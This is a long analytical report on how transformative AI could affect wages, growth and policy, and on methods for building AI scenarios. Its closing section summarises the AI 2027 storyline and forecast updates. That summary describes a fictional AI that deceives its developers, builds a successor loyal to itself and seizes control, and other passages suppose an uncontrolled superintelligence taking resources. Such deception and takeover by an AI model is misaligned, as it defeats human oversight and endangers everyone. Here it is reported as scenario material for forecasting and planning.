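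If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines will eventually be able to do them all, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh think there may be such a limit because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Wages could still keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic" jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

In the 20-year simulation, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. With the published starting values, the wage begins at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a loss of almost two-thirds. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. A fourth simulation, which the IMF article left out, has a burst of automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start growing again in about the ninth year, when capital catches up. In the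 first few years, a government could not tell from wages alone whether the loss was permanent.

Output growth in both AGI simulations eventually reaches 18 percent a year. This assumes that each unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year once machines can do everything. If it yielded a fifth of a unit, the same formula would give growth of 3 percent, so the rapid growth is a less robust result than the fall in wages.

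The model also gives all the capital to one representative household, which grows richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts, so the same future would be a disaster for someone with no savings. Korinek is hopeful because the machines that lower wages also produce the wealth that could compensate workers.

### Scarce resources and automated research

People can build more computers and robots, but not more land, and the supply of minerals is limited. When Korinek and Suh extended their business-as-usual simulation to include a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years and labour stopped being scarce after 25. As capital grows, each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, so investment becomes less profitable and the capital stock eventually stops growing. Automation continues and outpaces capital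 growth, even when some tasks always remain for people. Slow progress at the assistant level therefore does not guarantee rising wages.

Scarcity also affects what a wage can buy. Korinek suggests in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. A worker might then afford far more computing but less living space.

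Automated research has the opposite effect. After a collapse, the wage in the model equals A, so discoveries that raise productivity also raise wages. Korinek and Suh show that, with enough automation, growth can accelerate until output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that. They expect scarce resources to eventually slow both production and research, but they do not combine the two effects in one model. The review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* likewise concludes that wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output.

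### Economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Korinek and Suh assume that firms use machines for a task as soon as doing so is technically possible and profitable. Most economists expect adoption to take much longer, so they forecast smaller changes in wages and growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey, which took about eight hours on average, asked for forecasts of the American economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. Respondents were told that these scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

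On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent if progress was rapid, meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The AI specialists expected 5.3 percent in the rapid case, which is less than a third of the growth rate in the AGI simulations.

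The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to doubt a boom by 2030, but they are weaker for the late 2040s, because firms would by then have had nearly two decades to adopt the AI in the rapid scenario.

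About 62 percent of American adults have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected this share to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050 across all scenarios, and to 55 percent if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the drop in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They base this estimate on a comparison of the slow and rapid scenarios, and they caution that worlds with rapid progress may also differ in other ways.

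The medians also leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of estimates and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent by 2050 after rapid progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the effects of highly capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

### Separating capability from adoption

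*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, treats capability and adoption as separate inputs. It describes modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States by 2030, without attaching probabilities. The boost to productivity depends on the product of three numbers: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the gain each time they do.

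The table combines their assumptions with results from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model. The last row is GDP multiplied by labour's share.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
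| GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income from labour | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario, and owners of capital receive almost all the extra income. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that fast growth would bring a tax windfall that could pay for help for displaced workers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). But because total wages are about the same in every scenario, a government that relied on wage taxes would collect little of that windfall.

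The ministry in the earlier examples would do even worse, because it depends on office workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, all workers earn the same wage, and it collapses. But the 2026 model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so the work of electricians and builders becomes more valuable as office work gets cheaper.

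Because adoption is set separately, the model can also be run with extreme capability and modest adoption, a combination that all three scenarios leave out. With extreme capability and extreme adoption, the productivity term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.24, where 0.6 is the adoption rate and 0.80 is the logarithmic gain per task. If adoption stayed at the modest level of 20 percent, the term would be 0.08, a third as large. Clark expects something like this. He told NPR in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he thinks AI will "get really, really good" but spread through the economy more slowly.

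Outside economists who read a draft disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity, because physical work still delays research in the model. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

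### Policies grouped by scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine proposals, mostly from outside researchers, by how much disruption AI causes. Four are for nearly all scenarios, including subsidies of about $10,000 a year for employers who train workers, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. For moderate disruption, with measurable job losses and falling wages, it lists support for displaced workers, initially costing about $700 million a year, and taxes on computing power or AI output. The proposals for fast-moving scenarios are national funds that own stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and new revenue sources such as a low tax on business wealth.

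A government can use these groups to decide what to consider, but not when to act. Anthropic's (2026) *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, uses triggers, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that start a prepared response. The main trigger is the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would give people investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies, and insure workers against moving to lower-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and help people who had used them up. A third tier is for a world in which most people no longer earn an income from work.

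The unemployment rate is easy to measure and widely understood, but it may not show the fall in labour force participation that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so participation could fall to 55 percent while unemployment stayed at 5 percent. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch participation, wages and labour's share of income.

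Waiting for a trigger may also leave too little time to act. In the 2026 model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a ministry that needed four years to pass a capital tax could not wait to see which scenario it was in. Anthropic accepts this argument for the investment accounts, which have to start early because they need years to grow.

Anthropic warns that policies suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying income more closely to employment. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff might have this effect. They would make sense in Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation, where demand for labour recovers, but if demand never recovered, they would only delay a change in how people receive income.

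Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement once unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided they applied to every firm. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that limited automation from about year 14 could keep wages growing when they would otherwise collapse. The loss of output was small at first, but it eventually grew to almost everything that full automation could have produced. Such limits are therefore more attractive as a way to gain time than as a permanent policy.

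### The missing economics of superintelligence

In Korinek and Suh's main model, the share of automated tasks cannot exceed 100 percent, so an AI system that only just matches people at every task and one that far surpasses every expert produce the same wages, unless the better one also raises general productivity. The 2026 model ends in 2030 and leaves out catastrophic risks and runaway growth. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek sketches a human economy and an AI economy developing side by side, which comes closer to describing the superintelligent level.

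All of these models also assume that the owners of machines keep them and receive the income from them. This is reasonable for AI that people control, but a superintelligent system outside human control could take the resources for itself. Compensating workers from the profits would then be impossible, however large the economy became. A finance ministry writing a scenario for this level should therefore decide who controls the AI in that scenario before estimating wages or tax receipts.

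## How to build a set of scenarios

A scenario writer has to combine AI capability with several other uncertainties, including who controls the most capable AI, how well its developers protect it from theft, and whether rival states cooperate. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible futures, but people can only use a few. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a survey of ways to map paths to human-level AI, gives two to eight scenarios as typical for traditional methods. Methods of building a set differ mainly in how they reduce the possible futures to such a small number.

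### From a decision to a list of factors

Planners begin with a decision and a time horizon. Suppose a government has to decide by 2028 how to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI, and wants rules that will still work in 2040. It can ignore anything that would not affect that choice, however uncertain or important otherwise.

The planners then list the critical uncertainties. They leave out anything that is nearly certain and anything the government will decide, because its decisions are the policies it wants to test. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change a factor that another has to accept. For example, a treaty between the United States and China is a critical uncertainty for Portugal, but the US government can partly decide whether it happens.

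Each factor needs a few values that cover every possibility without overlapping, which is hard to do. *Definitions for Conditions* lists values that closely match those in a survey from *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). One of its periods for the arrival of high-level AI is "before 2040" and the next is 2035 to 2070, so an arrival in 2037 fits both. Its highest value for capability combines human-level AGI with the ability to improve itself into superintelligence, so that value can't describe a scenario in which AI reaches the general level and stays there.

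Once the values are clear, the planners combine them and run a consistency check to remove combinations whose values cannot occur together. They choose a few contrasting combinations from those that remain, write a narrative for each, and name early signs that would show which future was approaching.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the tests that planners commonly apply to a finished set of scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure, so a set that showed the same AI boom with high, medium and low growth would fail.

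### One factor, or a grid of two

The simplest sets of scenarios vary a single factor. Korinek's scenarios vary the time until AGI. Convergence Analysis also cites Anthropic, which has planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios of how hard it is to make AI safe. Such sets are easy to explain, but they cannot show how factors interact.

Convergence Analysis illustrates the problem by combining the two examples into nine scenarios. Someone who looked at each factor separately might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy safety problems to hard ones. But if the safety problems are easy, AGI in five years could be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) similarly criticizes small scenario sets and varying one input at a time, because both miss compounding effects. It says their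 main advantage is that policymakers find narratives easy to follow.

In a two-by-two grid, planners choose the two uncertainties they consider most important, take two contrasting values of each, and write a scenario for each of the four cells. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, where the axes are whether the oil cartel stayed united and whether the Middle East stayed at peace. War with a united cartel leads to an embargo, while peace with a divided cartel allows growth to continue. They don't develop the other two cells, which they consider less insightful. One of these, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was Shell's surprise-free projection at the time.

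The grid's weakness is that planners still have to assume something about every factor they left out. If a government crosses capability with cooperation, each of the four stories still needs some level of security and some rule about who can use the best models. The writers may fill these in out of habit, for instance by always pairing open access with a lack of cooperation, without anyone noticing that this was a choice. A two-by-two grid also has no room for three capability levels. Four factors can make six different grids, so the scenarios depend heavily on which two factors the planners pick.

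### Twenty-four combinations

Morphological analysis can handle many factors. The planners list every factor with its values, form every possible combination and remove those that fail the consistency check. For its decision on regulation, the government might use these four factors:

- **Capability:** AI is at the assistant, general or superintelligent level.
- **Security:** It holds if the operators of the leading systems keep out thieves and saboteurs, and otherwise fails.
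- **Frontier access:** It is concentrated if a few companies or governments control the most capable models, and open if anyone can download them.
- **International cooperation:** The leading AI powers either keep to a joint agreement on developing AI or do not.

These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The planners might argue that a superintelligent system would need so much computing power, and be so valuable to armed forces, that no owner would let the public have it. Ruling out superintelligence with open access removes four combinations. They might also argue that states cannot enforce joint limits on something anyone can download. Ruling out open access with cooperation removes four more, because two of the six combinations with both involve superintelligence and have already been removed. That leaves 16 combinations, with six at the assistant level, six at the general level and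 four at the superintelligent level.

Both exclusions are doubtful. A superintelligent system could become openly available without its owner's consent if a thief published a stolen copy. Openly available models have also been only months behind the best ones, so another developer might soon release an equivalent. The argument for exclusion is more convincing when security holds. A planner could therefore remove only the two combinations with superintelligence, open access and working security, and keep the two in which security fails. A check that compares values two at a time cannot express this rule, because it involves three factors.

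The argument against combining open access with cooperation depends on what "cooperation" means. If it means joint limits on who may have powerful AI, the two are incompatible almost by definition. But *Definitions for Conditions* describes cooperation as a world that treats AI as a global public good, and open models would suit that world well. States could also agree to report accidents or protect power grids without restricting access to any model.

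In a network analysis of their survey, Kilian and colleagues found cooperation, decentralised access and a distributed form of superintelligence in the same group. This is weak evidence that the three could occur together, because the groups reflect similarities in how respondents rated each item. Still, a planner who applied both exclusions would have discarded every combination that paired decentralised access with either of the other two.

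Wrongly excluding a scenario usually does more harm than wrongly including one, because planners can drop an unnecessary scenario later but seldom return to one they have ruled out. It is therefore safer to exclude only combinations that contradict themselves and to keep those that are merely unlikely. A surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, seemed improbable to Ridgway's fellow officers but involved no contradiction.

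### Consistency as a matter of degree

Some planners score consistency instead of using a yes-or-no check. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines the distant future of human technology, rated the consistency of each pair of values from 0 to 3. It kept the pairs that scored 2 or 3 and ended with three viable scenarios for global conditions. Anthropic's Claude supplied arguments about the pairs, and people made the decisions. Scores show which exclusions were close, but this cut-off also removed pairs with "low consistency", which may still be possible.

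Another method, cross-impact balance, weighs several influences at once. Experts rate how strongly each value encourages or discourages every other, for example from −3 to +3. A combination passes if each factor has the value that the rest of the combination supports most. Suppose open access scores −2 for cooperation and +2 for its absence, while a security failure that frightens every government scores +3 for cooperation and −3 for its absence. If the capability level has no effect, cooperation totals +1 and its absence −1. The method would therefore favour cooperation in a world with open access and failed security, a combination the earlier rule excluded.

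Collecting so many judgements from experts takes a long time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) used a panel of simulated experts instead, for scenarios about energy. It also introduced random shocks to test whether one scenario would switch into another. Simulated panels are easy to run again when conditions change. But if one language model simulates all the experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have worked in different places.

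### Choosing the final set

The government now has 16 combinations and needs about six, including at least one good and one bad outcome at each capability level. If the only superintelligence scenario were a disaster and the only assistant-level scenario were pleasant, officials might conclude that capability determines the outcome and that their rules hardly matter. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) similarly recommends writing scenarios for AI and for the society around it separately, then connecting the two sets.

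The table shows one possible selection from the 16.

| Level | Security | Access | Cooperation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Holds | Concentrated | No | Good: a few firms sell reliable assistants, and hospitals and schools check their work |
| Assistant | Fails | Open | No | Bad: saboteurs hide a flaw in a free model, and banks in 30 countries have to close for a week |
| General | Fails | Open | No | Good: thieves publish a leading model, prices fall, and small firms share in the gains |
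| General | Holds | Concentrated | Yes | Bad: a treaty licenses four companies, which take most of the income that people used to earn |
| Superintelligent | Holds | Concentrated | Yes | Good: states test every system together and keep the ability to shut it down |
| Superintelligent | Fails | Concentrated | No | Bad: a rival state copies the leading model, both sides skip safety tests, and people lose control |

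Each value in the table appears with both a good and a bad outcome, so officials will not conclude that cooperation always helps or that open access always harms. They will have to ask what made the difference in each case. The even split between good and bad outcomes is a design choice and does not reflect how likely each is. Because the first exclusion was so doubtful, the government might add a seventh scenario in which thieves publish a superintelligent model.

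### Narratives and early signs

A row in the table describes where a scenario ends, and the writer has to explain how the world gets there. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the oil cartel to show why that path needs its own consistency check. A united cartel can impose an embargo and later split. Each event is possible when it happens, but if the writer forgets to end the embargo, the story has a divided cartel enforcing a joint policy. They add that language models can write scenarios that read smoothly but often fail to keep them consistent.

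In the good scenario for general AI, the writer has to explain why the theft did not lead to a wave of cyberattacks. Perhaps software companies had used the same model for a year to repair their products. If the writer cannot find a believable reason, the combination may belong with a bad outcome.

Sarma and colleagues report a dispute about how much detail such narratives should have. Supporters of detailed AI scenarios argue that critics must then say which intermediate step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole. Both are right, since detail makes a story easier to criticise but less probable.

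Early signs are useful only if they are more likely in some scenarios than in others. Rising investment in AI would fit nearly every row of the table. But if a rival state's new model repeated the peculiar mistakes of a leading company's unreleased model, that would be evidence of theft and point towards the last row. A shrinking gap between open and closed models would be a sign of open access. The government can use such signs as triggers.

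### Factor by factor through 486 combinations

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can work through the combinations of about four to six factors by hand, depending on how many values each factor has. Researchers who wanted to include more factors have had to make trade-offs.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether European Union competition law, which prohibits cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position, would still be enforceable as AI advanced. By Convergence Analysis's count, their paper had four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They assessed the factors one at a time instead of assessing every combination.

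*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a shorter version with six factors, explains the conclusions. It predicts that, all else being equal, enforcement will be weaker when AI is more capable, because a company could use the AI to conceal a cartel. Fast development also weakens enforcement, since a fine that arrives years later cannot bring back competitors that have left the market. Enforcement is easier if computing power is the scarce input, because regulators can measure it and order a company to divide it. It is also easier against a monopolist than against one of many similar firms, because regulators can prove market power more easily.

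Comparing scenarios "all else being equal" hides how the factors interact. Suppose that at the assistant level, regulators win 70 percent of their cases against a monopolist and 50 percent against a firm with several rivals. At the superintelligent level, a monopolist can hide evidence and influence officials, so regulators win only 10 percent of their cases against it and 30 percent against a firm with rivals. An analyst who compared the two market structures only at the assistant level would conclude that monopoly raises the regulators' success rate by 20 percentage points, and would miss that it lowers the rate by 20 points at the superintelligent level.

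Hua and Belfield mention that a monopoly might concentrate enough wealth and power to weaken enforcement, but their method can't show at which capability level that danger would outweigh the advantage. It still gives lawyers a clear list of features to watch, which may be enough for a first study of a legal question.

### Fifteen million combinations and a survey

Kilian and colleagues used morphological analysis with 14 dimensions, including capability, speed of progress, the kind of organisation that leads and the strength of international governance. They report 47 values, but their results list 46, with four values in each of four dimensions and three in each of the other ten. This gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations.

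Comparing values in pairs makes the number of combinations manageable, because 46 values in 14 dimensions form only 981 pairs of values from different dimensions. Rejecting a single pair can also remove many combinations. If both values come from dimensions with three values, it removes a ninth of the total, or about 1.7 million.

Kilian and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, risk specialists and other interested people to judge the values. They received 79 responses about how likely each value was and 42 about its impact on security and stability. They scored each pair of values by averaging the two separate ratings, then sorted 1,120 pairs into four clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar scores. They chose the number of clusters themselves, as k-means requires.

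The four clusters became four scenarios. In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and AI remains weak for more than 40 years. In Accelerating Change, large technology companies gain power as AI develops faster than institutions can adapt. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, many modest systems together become hard to control. In Emergence, a non-Western state achieves a sudden leap in capability during an arms race, and power-seeking AI is the main danger.

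The averaging is a serious flaw because respondents rated each value by itself, so their ratings contain no direct information about which values belong together. Low capability received a likelihood score of 27, slow progress 33, and a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in capability, 45. Low capability plainly fits with slow progress and contradicts a fast takeoff, yet the contradictory pair looks more likely because it averages 36 and the consistent pair only 30.

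A strict consistency check could have corrected this, but it is unclear how much the check removed. Kilian and colleagues give only one example of an inconsistency, a value paired with itself, and they report 1,120 remaining pairs when their listed dimensions allow only 981. The likelihood scores are not coherent probabilities either, since those for the three arrival periods add up to 151 percent. Convergence Analysis adds that the scenarios can be no more predictive than the expert judgements behind them.

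The final set has a larger problem for planning by capability level. The clusters separate low scores from high ones, so the scenarios broadly run from weak AI with little impact to powerful AI with large impact. The sudden leap to highly capable AI occurs only in Emergence, together with an arms race and systems that seek power. A government that relied on these four scenarios would have none in which highly capable AI arrives under strong international governance, though that may be the future it most wants to bring about.

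### A map of the disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) maps how the factors affect one another. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The map starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, continues through possible routes to high-level AI and the speed of its progress, and ends with ways people might lose control. Convergence Analysis counts 26 main factors in the map, each with factors of its own.

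The arrows on the map show which beliefs should influence others. For example, someone who becomes more confident that AI can redesign itself should also expect faster progress. Some arrows represent causes, while others show only that one factor is evidence about another.

According to Convergence Analysis, one advantage of this method over the others is that a planner can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effect through to the risk of catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues also built software that can store probability estimates, though filling it in would take a lot of work. For example, fully describing a yes-or-no factor that depends on five other yes-or-no factors takes 2⁵ = 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of the five.

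Convergence Analysis warns that the method is also fragile, because a missing factor or a wrong link can distort everything that follows from it. It doubts that a straightforward diagram can capture the complex and unprecedented dynamics of AI risk, and notes that safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, reviews the project's limitations and argues for automating such maps. Automation would reduce the work, but someone would still have to judge whether the links were right.

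### Exploring thousands of cases by computer

In exploratory modelling, a computer tests a policy in thousands of possible cases, and the planners study where the policy fails. They need a model that connects the uncertain factors to a result, but they don't need to say how likely each case is.

Suppose the finance ministry plans to start drafting its capital tax when AI reaches the general level, which could happen in any year from 2030 to 2049. The tax could take two to six years to pass, and wage-tax receipts could start to fall zero to nine years after AI reaches that level. In whole years, this makes 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 cases. The plan fails in the 400 cases where the tax passes after receipts start to fall.

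The year AI reaches the general level does not affect the result, because the ministry always starts work that year. A planner who wrote three scenarios with different arrival dates would be varying the wrong factor.

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains how to search such results for the combinations of inputs most strongly associated with failure. In the ministry's results, 400 cases meet the condition "receipts fall within three years", and the plan fails in 340 of them, or 85 percent. The ministry could write a narrative about firms that adopt AI unusually fast, because its plan is weakest there.

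The ministry cannot read the 400 failures as a 40 percent chance that the plan will fail, because it chose the ranges itself and had no reason to think every case equally likely. The cases are also limited to futures that the model can represent. None of the 1,000 includes a war, or a superintelligent system that takes the capital the ministry hoped to tax, and running a million cases through the same model would not add them.

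Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote Polyscene, a program that generates whole sequences of events. The user describes the actors, what they want and which events are possible under which conditions. The program then finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce, without favouring the likely ones. One test had six countries and therefore 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight narratives. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and the set included a scenario ending in each of them.

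In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The successes are less impressive than predictions made beforehand would have been, because the researchers built the program after the events and could have been influenced by what they knew. But unlike a workshop, the program can be run again whenever the world changes, so other researchers could test it on events that have not yet happened.

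## Detailed storylines and the effect of scenarios on judgement

Polyscene searches for every outcome that a few events can produce, whereas a storyline writer follows one path in detail and adds dates. Readers can picture such a story easily and check its claims later, but they may also overestimate how likely it is. Psychologists have measured this effect, and a few experiments have tested whether scenario exercises improve people's decisions.

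### Writing forwards from the present

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, begins with a history of 2022 as Kokotajlo expected it to go. He then assumed that all of it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. At each step, the writer asks what companies, governments and users would really do next. A finance ministry using this method might write that firms cut junior hiring in 2028, then ask how universities, unions and opposition parties would respond in 2029.

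Kokotajlo chose this order because most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach one. The method also made him notice how little he knew. At several points he found a development implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better.

Many of his guesses about technology were good. He expected American controls on chip exports, training runs costing more than $100 million, and models that reason by writing notes to themselves. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of models that call on each other, which developers now call agent frameworks. He also predicted that AI assistants would finally work in 2026.

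*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024. One person judged the predictions and changed several grades after consulting Eli Lifland, who had worked with Kokotajlo on his next storyline.

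Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He had thought that developers would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. His largest error was predicting that by 2026 AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia.

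The propaganda error shows a weakness of writing a scenario in chronological order. Kokotajlo made AI propaganda widespread in his chapter for 2024 and then treated it as fact, so he had to work out its consequences for 2025 and 2026. A mistake in an early chapter can grow this way, even if the writer reasons well from it. The method can also lead a writer to questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought about how chatbots would learn to describe their own feelings only because his story had reached the point where millions of people were asking them.

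He never finished the chapter for 2027, in which AI took over. In a later note on *What 2026 looks like*, he said that many readers who expected AGI to be at least 20 years away had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing where they led. Evidently, readers can accept each step of a scenario while rejecting the outcome it leads to.

### From coding assistants to superintelligence

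Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed storyline. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

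The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives the main steps. A speed of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes quickly but needs careful management | 1.5 |
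| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 |

These speeds are lower than one might expect from the amount of AI labour. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast because experiments still need computing power and each extra coder adds less. The speeds also apply only to progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal rate. Speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold therefore makes overall progress 0.5 × 10 +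 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast.

In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI. If it keeps racing, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task follows in December, so the general level lasts about five months. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A finance ministry that needed four years to pass a capital tax would finish in time only near the slow end of that range.

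China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and is soon only a few months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's training rewards its models for seeming honest as well as for being honest, because the company can tell the two apart only on a narrow range of checkable tasks. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and is willing to deceive the company to do so.

The story splits into two endings when a committee of company leaders and officials learns that Agent-4 may be working against them. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, AI gradually takes control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. These models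 lead to a superintelligence that obeys its operators, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the story as AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030, which omits the slowdown ending.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the race ending by writing forwards. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In 2021, Kokotajlo had criticised other writers for choosing the outcome first, as he and his colleagues did here. The slowdown is therefore better evidence that a good outcome is possible than that it is likely.

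### The most likely year and the median

The title also misled people about the date. The authors' forecasts for AGI had 2027 as the mode, or single most likely year. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, was later. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the total passes 50 percent, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

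AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. By January 2026, they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. Some newspapers compared the old mode, or most likely year, with Kokotajlo's new median, which exaggerated the change. His median had moved much further between 2018 and the end of 2022, from about 2070 to 2027.

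The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents had improved faster than he and Lifland expected, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

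In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers with AI work U times as fast as without it, the gain is U − 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(U at the automated coder − 1) / (U today − 1)]

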